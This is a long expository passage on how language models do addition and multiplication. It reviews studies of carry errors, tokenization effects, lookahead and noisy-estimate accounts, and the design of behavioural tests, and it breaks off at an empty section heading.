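Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that their models did badly at first, such as adding and subtracting numbers up to a few hundred. At ten stages of fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B, they estimated which connections between its attention heads and MLPs mattered most for each task and kept the top 5%. Accuracy improved throughout. The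 set of heads and MLPs changed rather little, while the connections changed two to three times as much, mainly in the middle layers.

The evidence doesn't establish whether fine-tuning built a new method from old parts. Five percent of the connections may still involve most of the heads and MLPs, in which case the list of parts could hardly change. A map of connections also doesn't show what information passes along them, so the fine-tuned model might follow the same rules as before and apply them more reliably. Someone who sees only the outputs could tell that the model gets more sums right, but not whether its method has changed.

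Researchers can also give a model a new method without training it. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, calculated the weights for exact addition, subtraction and multiplication and wrote them into two small models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. The new circuits took up less than 0.06% of the weights. On 1,200 six-digit problems in one test format, the altered models got 99.17% and 100% right, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% for versions fine-tuned on 12,800 examples instead.

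That improvement would be obvious. But the old and new versions would give the same answers to easy sums such as 36+59, which the original models could presumably do already. If the result holds up beyond this single-author preprint, two versions can share more than 99.9% of their weights and still calculate in entirely different ways.

Developers also train models to write long reasoning before they answer. This training might change how a model adds within a forward pass, or only how much it writes before answering. We can't tell which from higher accuracy on final answers.

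### One set of weights, several routes

A model with the same weights may answer at once, write out steps or call a calculator. The difference this makes is clearest in multiplication. When Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers without requesting steps, it got 82% of two-digit problems right but only 5% of five-digit ones.

Their own small transformers learned multiplication in two formats. In the direct format, the answer immediately follows "57257 × 51422 =". In the written-out format, the network first multiplies 57,257 by each digit of 51,422, starting with 57257 × 5 = 286285, and then gives the answer. It doesn't write out the addition of these five partial products, so it still has to add them, carries included, in the forward passes that produce the final line. The format makes this easier by putting the units digit first, so the network can handle carries from right to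 left.

With a calculator, the model only has to pass on the problem and copy the result. All three routes can produce 2,944,269,454, and a service may show only that number, hiding any steps or calculator use. An outsider who had seen a model fail at five-digit products would notice if it suddenly got them all right, but a calculator, hidden steps or new weights would each explain the improvement. The outsider wouldn't notice any change with 36+59, because the model already got it right.

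### Testing the next version

A finding about how one version of a model adds may not hold for another, even if they share an origin, because further training or direct editing can change how a model calculates. Two versions can also get similar scores with different methods. A grokking network, for example, scores 100% on its training sums both when it has memorized them and after it has learned a general way to add.

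Findings about a model's overall method are more likely to carry over between versions than findings about specific neurons. After a little more training, a model might still work out the last digit separately from the rough total, but a neuron in layer 24 that responded to results between 150 and 180 might no longer do so.

To confirm such a finding, researchers have to intervene in the new version and get the effect that the old account predicts. If they replace the information about the last digit, for instance, only the last digit of the answer should change. Finding the same waves again would not be enough, as the LSTM's unreadable digits show. The test is fairly easy to repeat between two saved copies of one model, because every neuron keeps its place and researchers can intervene on the same ones. When the models differ in size, no neuron has an obvious counterpart, so researchers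 have to search from scratch.

People without access to the weights can only give both versions the same sums and compare the answers. Different answers show that something has changed, but it may be the calculator or the hidden instructions rather than the network. The two versions may also use different methods on the same sums and still get the same answers.

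## What do a model's mistakes reveal about its method?

Several different errors could lead a model to answer 85 to 36+59. The most obvious is a dropped carry, but a model could make the same mistake with a method that doesn't involve carrying. For example, it might combine a rough total with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. If it estimates the total as somewhere from 79 to 88, it will answer 85, the only number in that range that ends in 5. A model that misreads 59 as 49 and then adds correctly will also answer 85.

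It takes several wrong answers to tell these faults apart. A model whose only fault is dropping carries will always get 31+42 right, because that sum has no carry. A model with a poor rough total might answer 63 or 83 to the same sum, and it should sometimes answer 105 to 36+59. A model that misreads fives as fours will get 50+20 wrong.

### Bugs in subtraction

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton diagnosed schoolchildren this way in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). They noticed that many wrong subtraction answers come from carefully following a slightly wrong procedure, and they called the faulty steps bugs. A pupil with one common bug subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 60−23, this pupil takes 0 from 3 in the units column and answers 43 instead of 37.

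A pupil with a different bug usually borrows correctly but copies down the bottom digit whenever the top digit is 0. This pupil also answers 43. On 62−23, however, the first pupil answers 41 and the second correctly answers 39. This kind of diagnosis is more useful than a low mark because it predicts which problems the pupil will get wrong next and what the wrong answers will be.

The approach works because schools teach a known procedure, so researchers can list the ways it might go wrong, and because many pupils repeat the same bug. Neither condition clearly holds for language models. Nobody taught them a procedure step by step, and if the software samples their answers, they may answer the same question differently on the next try. Researchers have nevertheless looked for the school method's typical faults in models' answers.

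### Adding hundred-digit numbers

The largest study of this kind is Google's *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026). It asked several commercial models to add two random numbers of equal length and give just the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. A reply counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Even so, accuracy fell far below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually added with a short Python program, and it went wrong when it didn't run one or miscopied the result.

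The researchers then checked the wrong answers for two faults. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. They counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

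The other fault occurs at close carries, which are columns that add up to 9 or 10, including any carry into them. Bie and colleagues read each wrong answer from the left and stopped at the first wrong digit. If that digit was one too high and the next column to the right summed to 9, the model had carried when it shouldn't have. If the digit was one too low and the next column summed to 10, the model had failed to carry, as when an answer to 11+19 begins with 2 instead of 3.

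| Model | Wrong answers that fit one of the two faults |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Claude's mistakes were mostly close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments. Newer models have replaced most of these models, and their mix of mistakes may differ. Some of the models tested can reason in hidden text before they reply, so a mistake may have come from written steps even though they were told to give only the answer.

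Both categories come from column addition, but a model's mistakes can fit them even if it doesn't add in columns. The details of the pattern are more informative than the totals. A model that added in columns and occasionally forgot a carry at random would lose carries almost as often at 11 as at 10, because with random digits about 9.5% of columns sum to 10 and about 8.5% sum to 11. But Bie and colleagues found that mistakes at 9 and 10 were far more common than any other combination of a wrong digit and a neighbouring sum, so random forgetting can't be the main cause of these models' carry errors. Their method, whatever it is, is much less reliable when a column's sum is close to the carry threshold than when it is clearly above or below it.

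### Shifted numbers and split tokens

Misalignment errors also varied with the length of the numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so it could do better on 60-digit sums than on 59-digit ones, though a person would find the longer sum slightly harder. The cause is probably the way GPT-5's software splits long numbers into tokens. It groups the digits in threes from the left, and any one or two digits left over at the end form a shorter token. Numbers whose length is a multiple of three have no short token.

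The size of the shift also suggests that misalignment is related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which both read digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma read single digits and typically shifted by one, so in both cases the usual shift was one whole token. (The researchers inferred Claude's grouping from the token counts reported by Anthropic's counting service.) However, the single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help on balance and do harm mainly when their lengths are mixed.

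These mistakes are evidence about the method as well as the input. A misaligned answer begins with at least six digits that would be right for the shifted numbers. This suggests that the model first finds the pieces that belong together and then adds them, and that only the first step went wrong. A model that relied on an estimate of the whole total would be unlikely to produce such an answer.

Tokens had an even stronger effect on older models. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits, preceded by eight solved examples. It got 75.6% right when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when they had them. Here is one of the sums, with bars between the tokens that contain digits:

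| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Answer | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

Commas make each token of the answer cover the same digit places as the matching input tokens. Without them, the answer's extra digit shifts its tokens one place out of line with the input's. Other separators, such as spaces or hash signs, worked about as well as commas. Separators that kept the original grouping didn't help, which rules out the extra tokens as the cause of the improvement.

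When the answer was longer than either number and the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of the sums right. Apart from a handful with the wrong length or no valid number, its wrong answers all had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, although it presumably would for a pupil. On other sums, nearly all the mistakes were off by one in the last digit of a token, the digit that depends on a carry from a token the model hasn't written yet.

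Singh and Strouse took this regularity as a sign of an underlying algorithm, as cognitive scientists do with people, and as evidence that the model wasn't loosely matching the problem to similar ones in its training text. That seems reasonable, but the regularity does little to identify the algorithm. The model always got the fourth digit wrong, and the digit it gave instead followed almost no pattern beyond a slight preference for being off by one. Brown and Burton could name the faulty step because it predicted the exact wrong answer, whereas GPT-3.5's mistakes show where the calculation goes wrong but not which step fails.

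The effect of the grouping was just as strong in later versions of GPT-3.5, weaker in GPT-4, especially its June 2023 version, and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Three accounts of a wrong carry

There are more detailed explanations for close carries, all starting from the fact that a model writes from left to right and so has to predict a carry before it has written the columns that produce it.

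The simplest account treats each close carry as a separate gamble. Bie and colleagues suppose that a model handles everything else correctly and gets each close carry wrong with the same probability $p$. A sum with $n$ close carries then comes out right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2%, a sum with 15 close carries has a 74% chance of being right. To test the idea, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They chose $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate on these sums. Then they counted how many close carries the model got right before its first failure, and compared the counts with the prediction $p(1-p)^i$ for $i$ successes. The prediction fit Gemma 3 27B well and others more roughly. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the answer.

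This account describes how failures are distributed but doesn't explain them. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that they occur because models look only one column ahead. The researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, just before each model wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. The probes read that first digit accurately, the tens digit less well, and the units digit at most 24% of the time, where guessing would give about 10%. The researchers concluded that the models take the tens column into account and ignore the units.

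Their rule is precise enough to test. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in the next column, leaving out any carry into it. When two numbers are added, the carry into that column is 0 or 1, so the carry out of it must be one of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. These are equal unless $t$ is 9, and in that case the model guesses. For 147+293, the tens digits sum to 13, so there is certainly a carry and the answer starts with 4. For 147+255, they sum to 9. The units do carry, which makes the answer 402, but a model that can't see the units has to guess between 3 and 4.

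To check this, Baeumel and colleagues made five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying. When the tens digits didn't sum to 9, both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When they did sum to 9, the results were these:

| Tens digits sum to 9 | Mistral | Gemma | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units don't carry | 71% | 86% | 50% |
| Units carry | 77% | 81% | 50% |

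So the mistakes occur where the rule predicts, but there are fewer of them than it predicts. The models must have some information about the units column. The probes' poor results don't contradict this, because a model can encode that 7+5 is at least 10 without encoding that it ends in 2.

The researchers also point to overall accuracy. They calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But they treat all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs in one column out of ten, so the rule should be right 95% of the time. The close agreement with 97.4% is therefore partly luck.

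When there are more numbers to add, carries can be larger and more columns become ambiguous. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits sum to 28 and the carry into them could be anything from 0 to 3, so the carry out could be 2 or 3. The rule predicts that accuracy on the first digit will fall as the sum includes more numbers, to 87.8% for four and 54% for eleven, again counting all column sums equally. The two models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted, but somewhat faster for eight or more numbers. This doesn't favour the rule over other explanations, because any model that has trouble with borderline columns will do worse when there are more of them.

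Llama 3 provides a more specific test because it writes three digits per token. On three-digit sums, it had no trouble with carries that pass through a column that sums to 9, because it produces the whole answer at once. On six-digit sums such as 111,382+111,634, where a carry has to pass through such a column to reach the first token, its accuracy on the last digit of that token dropped sharply, but it did well when the carry came from the column right next to the token. Llama 3 thus seems to look ahead by about one digit rather than one token.

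Other evidence suggests that transformers can handle carries across more than one column. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, traced carrying to a few attention heads in the middle layers, each of which handles carries of a different length. A model with heads like these might still be less reliable over longer distances.

### Carrying as a noisy estimate

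Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. If the columns to the right of the current one have digit sums $t_1, t_2, t_3$ and so on, this quantity, which they call the carry potential, is

$$\Phi = \frac{t_1}{10} + \frac{t_2}{100} + \frac{t_3}{1000} + \dots$$

The correct carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. For the first digit of 147+255, the tens digits contribute 0.9 and the units 0.12, so $\Phi$ is 1.02 and the carry is 1. You get the same value by adding the parts of the two numbers after the first digit, 47+55=102, and dividing by 100. Estimating the carry potential therefore amounts to roughly adding those remaining parts.

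The researchers assume that the model's estimate differs from the true value by random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model makes a mistake when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of this is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers carries that come out too low and the second those that come out too high. Errors should be common when $\Phi$ is near a whole number and very rare when it is halfway between two.

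They tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The rate of off-by-one errors rose and fell as predicted, in a curve shaped like a row of bathtubs. The best fit had a noise level of about 0.05 and accounted for 80% of the variation. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B produced similar curves, with a slightly worse fit. The first and last digits of the answer followed a different pattern. The noise level in Qwen3-4B rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five, so it depends on the task as well as the model.

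The following example, which is not from any of these papers, shows how the three accounts differ. In each sum, both numbers have 2 as their hundreds digit, and the question is whether the model writes the correct first digit of the answer. The last column assumes noise of 0.05, a figure taken from sums of three longer numbers.

| Sum | Carry potential | Error if failures are independent | Error if the model looks one column ahead | Error if the estimate is noisy |
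|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240+251=491 | 0.91 | $p$ | 50% | about 4% |
| 244+255=499 | 0.99 | $p$ | 50% | about 42% |
| 252+253=505 | 1.05 | $p$ | 0% | about 16% |

The sums 240+251, 244+255 and 252+253 all contain a close carry, so if failures are independent, the error rate should be the same for each. A model that looks one column ahead can't tell the first two apart, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both, but it never fails on the third, where they sum to 10. If the model uses a noisy estimate, the units matter in all three. In 244+255, 44 and 55 add up to 99, so a slight overestimate is enough to make the answer begin with 5.

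The published error counts don't establish whether the model's mistakes fit the lookahead rule. Bie and colleagues include the incoming carry in their column sums, so their "10" covers both a plain 10, such as 5+5, and a 9 that becomes 10 because of a carry. The rule predicts mistakes only in the second case.

The results for Mistral and Gemma are more useful. If the units digits are random, noise of 0.05 predicts that when the tens digits sum to 9, the models will get the first digit right about 76% of the time if the units don't carry and about 68% if they do. The four measured accuracies, from 71% to 86%, are all closer to these figures than to the 50% that the lookahead rule predicts. The noise account also predicts mistakes on plain tens, but only about three in the relevant set of 100 sums. Mistral made none and Gemma made one, a shortfall too small to be strong evidence against the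 noise account.

This is evidence against a strict one-column limit, but not strong evidence for a continuous estimate. A model that checked the units column correctly half the time and guessed the other half would also score 75%. To distinguish that model from a noisy estimator, a researcher would have to vary the units digits while keeping the sum of the tens digits at 9.

### Looking inside for the cause

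Wen and colleagues also trained probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B, at the fifth digit of the answer. The probes identified the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%. They identified the correct answer digit with 94.9% accuracy, even though the model didn't always write that digit.

To find which part was causing the mistakes, the researchers calculated each digit from the probes' readings instead of using the model's output. This got 86.7% of the digits right. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the probe's column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. The information about carries is evidently less reliable than the information about column sums, as the model's mistakes had suggested.

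They also tried to change the carry directly. They took the direction that leads from typical activations for an answer of 4 to typical activations for a 5, and pushed individual activations along it. Digits with a carry potential close to a whole number changed after a smaller push than digits further away. I find this less persuasive, because they intervened in the last layer and along a direction defined by two different answers. Any digit that scored only slightly higher than the alternative would change easily, whatever the reason for the small difference.

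*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) found similar traces of the right answer in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained probes to read the first digit of the correct answer on 800 three-digit sums, about half of which the model had got wrong. In the last layers, the probes succeeded more than 90% of the time. The probes may have learned to add the two numbers themselves, so the researchers checked when those numbers became readable. Other probes could already read them in layer 5, but the correct answer became readable only much later.

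This makes it unlikely that the probes computed the results entirely by themselves. It doesn't show that the model had a finished correct answer and then failed to write it, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think it more plausible that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the result, which a probe can learn to clean up. That would fit either a noisy estimate of the carry or a model that combines several unreliable clues.

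### Different causes, similar mistakes

The three accounts are less separate than they look in the table. If a model's estimates are noisy, some close carries are much more likely to fail than others, but long random numbers contain a mixture of them, so the average failure rate per close carry stays about the same. For two random numbers and a small $\sigma$, that average is roughly $4\sigma$, so a failure rate of 2% per close carry corresponds to noise of about 0.005. Noisy estimates could therefore produce the pattern that Bie and colleagues found, and the pattern doesn't imply that the digits have no effect on which carries fail.

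Several methods could produce a noisy estimate. A model could compute the rough total in a separate path, as Haiku does, or use attention heads that handle carries of different lengths and sometimes fail. It could also read the total from a large circle on which neighbouring numbers are easily confused. These methods involve different internal steps, but all of them would produce most of their mistakes near the threshold. The mistakes therefore show how much information the model has about the later columns when it writes a digit, but not which method supplied it.

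Mistakes also come from an unusual selection of problems. Mistral and Gemma got nearly all their first digits right, and almost all the errors were on problems whose tens digits summed to 9. We can infer little from these errors about how the models handled the other problems. A model could look up common sums and estimate only the others, and its mistakes would come almost entirely from the estimates.

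None of the three accounts predicts an answer of 85 for 36+59. The units sum to 15, which isn't a close carry, and looking one column ahead is enough to detect it. The carry potential is 1.5, so with noise of 0.05 the estimate would have to be off by ten standard deviations to miss the carry. A model that did answer 85 would more likely have misread a digit, lost a carry at random or made a much rougher estimate than Qwen3-4B does.

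## Which behavioural tests can tell one method from another?

A model's mistakes on random sums often fit several methods, because nobody chose the sums to tell those methods apart. A researcher can design a better test by listing the candidate methods, choosing inputs on which they would give different outputs, and writing down the predictions before running the test.

The sum 36+59 can't distinguish the rival methods, since they all give 95. Base-nine sums work better. For 36+58, a base-ten table gives 94, while column addition that carries at 9 gives 105. Researchers need to write down the predictions before running the test, because many results seem to support both sides afterwards. If a model gets 23% of base-nine sums right, one person can cite the failures as evidence of memorised base-ten sums, and another can cite the successes as evidence of a general rule.

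The size of the predicted effect determines how many problems the test needs. Suppose one account predicts error rates of $p_1$ on one kind of sum and $p_2$ on another, while its rival predicts no difference. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. They then need roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

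problems of each kind. For error rates of 5% and 7%, that is about 2,200. The noisy-estimate account of carrying predicts error rates of about 4% on sums like 240+251 and 42% on sums like 244+255, and to tell those apart, 25 of each kind should be plenty. These have to be different problems, because repeating one question mostly shows how the model handles that question.

### Sums in other bases

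Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models of the time 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. Outside base ten, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so a model that ignored the instruction would get none right. They also checked whether the models had understood the instruction, by asking which number comes next. In base nine, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4, answering without written steps, did as follows:

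| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums right | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Next number right | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

These results fit neither simple account. A procedure that works equally well in any base should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, and one tied to base ten should score close to zero in base nine. GPT-4 also did better in bases eight and sixteen than in nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but which programmers use far less often. Its skill seems to have depended on how much it had trained on each base.

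The scores don't show which step went wrong. A model could convert 36 and 58 from base nine to 33 and 53, add them to get 86, and convert that back to 105. It might add correctly but make a mistake in the conversion, much as Llama-3.1-8B often reached the right total for a calendar question and then named the wrong month. Wu and colleagues discuss this kind of indirect method for another task, recalling a melody in an unfamiliar key. They also concede that some bases may be harder than others, since sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average.

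Prompts made a large difference. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step, its score rose to 38.6% in base nine but fell to 60.2% in base eight. Adding sixteen worked examples raised the base-nine score to 88.4%, so a good part of the original failure came from unfamiliarity rather than an inability to carry at 9. These models date from early 2023, and their scores are out of date. But a newer model's perfect score in base nine would leave the same question open, since the model might have learned base nine separately.

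### Letters in place of digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced the digits with other symbols but kept base ten. In one version, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 36 + 59 = 95 becomes ie + vc = cv. The prompt contained the full table for adding two letters, the column procedure and two worked examples. They reasoned that a model with an abstract rule for addition should do about as well with letters as with digits.

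| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.16% | 55.99% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have no robust rule. The paper's abstract gives accuracy with letters as 7.5% or less, but its detailed results contradict that figure.

The models may instead have a rule but apply it badly in an unfamiliar notation. The effect of length supports this, since most of the test sums were long and small slips add up. In one breakdown, Qwen2.5-7B solved 55% of letter sums with one to three digits. If it followed the column procedure and got each column right 74.5% of the time, it would solve 55% of two-digit sums, 23% of five-digit sums, 9% of eight-digit sums and 0.4% of nineteen-digit sums. The measured figures for the groups around the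 last three lengths were 24%, 9% and 0.4%. An error-prone but general procedure would therefore fail on almost all long sums without any change of method. The fit isn't conclusive, because in another breakdown the same model's accuracy drops from 29% to 0.07% between the two shortest groups, much faster than a constant slip rate allows.

People have similar trouble. Wu and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they manage under particular conditions. An adult adding ie and vc in their head would be slow and might make a mistake, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't add.

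Yan and colleagues also had digits stand for other digits, for example 0 for 1. Qwen2.5-7B then solved only 1.3% of the shortest sums. If the model lacked only an abstract rule, shifted digits should be about as hard as letters. Its much lower score with digits suggests that their usual meanings interfered. De Leeuw et al. (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, tested for such interference using addition in symbols with several levels of distracting meaning.

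Part of the drop may come from difficulty finding the columns, before any adding starts. Software that splits text into tokens usually groups letters by how often they occur together, so a token boundary may fall anywhere in a string such as "dcce".

Failure with letters also does not show how a model adds ordinary digits. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites such failures as support for the pattern-matching view. But when it probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, information about different aspects of a sum became readable at different layers, as one would expect if the model worked in stages. This is only a hint, because a model might not use everything that a probe can read.

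### Swapped numbers

Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that can do 36+59 but not 59+36 seems to have stored one sum and not the other. Yan and colleagues tested 50,000 pairs in both orders. When the software always chose the most probable token, Qwen2.5-7B got 7,442 pairs right in only one order. They take counts like this as evidence that a model does not understand addition.

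The count needs a baseline. Qwen2.5-7B got about 83% of the sums right. If its slips were independent of one another, the number of pairs with A+B right and B+A wrong would be about

$$0.83 \times 0.17 \times 50{,}000 \approx 7{,}055$$

and twice that if the count also includes pairs with only B+A right. The paper describes the count both ways. On either reading, 7,442 is roughly what careless slips would produce, or well below it.

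A stricter count shows more convincingly that the order matters for some sums. With random sampling, Yan and colleagues still found 151 pairs on which the model was right in all ten samples in one order and wrong in all ten in the other. If both orders had the same chance of success, a split like this would occur at most once or twice in a million pairs.

This excludes any method in which order can't matter, such as the one used by the small networks with fixed attention that only add the two embeddings together. It doesn't exclude column addition. A language model tracks each token's position, so a flaw in how it reads the second number, for example, could affect 59+36 but not 36+59, whatever method it uses.

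Passing the test is weak evidence too. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on examples showing that reordering a sum doesn't change it. After 10,000 to 20,000 examples, they were over 99% accurate on new cases. They did no better with the plus sign than with an invented operator, which suggests that they had learned the property without calculating any totals.

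### Longer numbers and missing examples

A model that uses a lookup table should fail on sums longer than any in its training data, while one that uses column addition should still solve them. Researchers who train a network themselves know the longest sum in its training data, but outsiders who test a commercial model can only assume that random fifty-digit sums are new to it.

A gradual decline in accuracy with length reveals little, because a single unchanging method can produce it. If about one column in five contains a close carry and a model gets 2% of those carries wrong, its accuracy falls from 92% at 20 digits to 67% at 100. A sudden drop at a particular length would be more informative, suggesting a limit on stored sums or on how far a carry can travel.

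Yan and colleagues argue that if a model follows a rule, its accuracy should never rise as numbers get longer. They report that many models did worse at four to six digits than at eight to ten. But accuracy can also rise because of how software splits numbers into tokens, as it probably does for GPT-5.

A model may also use different methods for numbers of different lengths. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) compares how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of different lengths, up to nine digits, and concludes that the model has not learned one general algorithm. If so, a failure on nine-digit numbers would be poor evidence about how the model adds two-digit numbers.

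Long sums also test skills other than addition. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, found that models of that period got worse even at copying as the number of symbols grew, and that repeated symbols also caused trouble. Some of the newer models that Bie and colleagues tested often kept generating digits far past the end of the answer, sometimes thousands of them. A length test should therefore include a copying task with equally long numbers. Adding 1 to a row of fifty 9s tests long carries, but it also tests whether the model can keep its place in a row of identical digits. A sum like 3,641+6,359 carries in every column without repetitive inputs, although its answer, 10,000, is still repetitive.

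Researchers who control the training can withhold a block of examples from the middle of the range. A network that has learned a rule should still answer the withheld examples correctly. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports several such tests. In one, researchers withheld every sum whose two numbers were both near 50 and trained a transformer on the rest. The trained networks had poor accuracy inside the missing block, and these "holes" moved when the researchers moved the block. The paper concludes that the networks rely on similar examples from their training.

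The result is strong evidence against a rule that treats all digits and columns alike, but weaker evidence against column addition in general. If the missing block covers all pairs of numbers from 40 to 60, the network never sees two numbers whose tens digits are each 4 or 5. A network that learned a separate table of digit sums for each column would lack the tens-column sums for those pairs, so it would fail on them too.

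Comparing accuracy across digit positions can also fail to distinguish shortcuts from long multiplication. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models learning multiplication soon mastered the first and last digits of the answer but struggled with the middle ones, and interpreted this U-shaped pattern as evidence of shortcuts. But in long multiplication of two five-digit numbers, the last column contains one product of digits, while the middle column contains five, plus a larger carry. Someone who used long multiplication and made occasional slips would also do worst in the middle.

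### Output probabilities

Two methods that give the same answers may assign them different logits or probabilities. The logit test for the Clock and the Pizza relied on such differences, because every network tested answered every problem correctly. Probabilities can also reveal small differences with fewer samples than counting wrong answers requires.

The swap test would benefit from reading the model's probabilities directly. Yan and colleagues' definition is that a model should give an answer about the same probability whichever order the numbers are added in, but they estimated these probabilities from ten samples. Direct readings would show small differences even on sums that the model always gets right.

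A model's error rate doesn't show what probability it gives the wrong digit in each sum. For sums like 244+255, the noisy-estimate account predicts that a model will begin its answer with a 5 about 42% of the time. The model might reach that rate by giving 5 a probability of 42% in every sum, or by giving nearly all the probability to a single digit each time, with that digit being 5 in 42% of the sums. Both patterns fit the account unless someone has specified beforehand how noise in the estimate should affect the logits.

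Formatting also affects the probabilities, because a model may split its probability between "95" and the opening of a sentence such as "The answer is". Researchers should therefore compare only the probabilities of the candidate numbers. If the model has already written "so the total is 95" in its reasoning, the probability of 95 in the final answer will be close to 100% however it did the sum.

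### Two models with the same mistakes

Two models will fail on some of the same problems by chance, so shared failures don't by themselves show that the models use the same method. If each model gets 10% of sums wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail on 1% of the sums.

If two models fail on the same sums more often than chance predicts, this may only mean that the same sums are hard for both. Suppose that a fifth of the sums contain a difficult carry, and that each model independently gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each model has an error rate of 10%, but both fail on 5% of the sums, five times the 1% expected by chance. A fairer test compares the models on equally difficult sums and checks whether they give the same wrong answer, not just whether both are wrong.

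Two models can give identical wrong answers for reasons other than a shared method. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o both tend to misalign long numbers by three places, and both read digits in groups of three. Models may also have learned from much of the same text, including its mistakes, and some developers train one model on another's answers.

Da Pelo and colleagues call the general error the "ascription fallacy": explaining a system's output by the mechanism that produces the same output in people. They make the point about Centaur, a model trained on human choices, but it applies equally to comparisons between two language models. Differences in the pattern of mistakes are somewhat more useful. If one model fails mainly at close carries and another mainly at lengths that leave a short token, the two process sums differently at some stage, though they may differ only in how they read the digits.

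### Time and written steps

Psychologists can often learn things from response times that answers don't reveal. A child who adds by counting up from 9 needs four counts for 9+4 and two for 9+2, so 9+4 should take longer. A child who remembers both answers should take about the same time on each.

A single forward pass takes no more computation for a hard sum than for an easy one of the same length, so timing it doesn't help to tell one method from another. The delay a user notices depends on the length of the text, the hardware and how busy the service is.

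When a model writes out its reasoning, each token takes another forward pass, so the number of tokens roughly measures the work and can replace response time in tests of the written procedure. If a model adds column by column and writes one step per column, it should write about twice as much text for twenty-digit numbers as for ten-digit ones. If the text stays the same length, the model is not writing out every column. The token count doesn't show what happens within each pass, where the model may look up 6+9 or compute it by representing numbers as points on circles.

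Training can also affect length by making a model wordy or terse. Extra text doesn't always help, either. When Yan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write the running total at every step of a letter sum, its accuracy on the shortest sums fell from 55% to 29%. It is safest to compare sums within one model, with the same prompt and number of digits.

### When a model mixes methods

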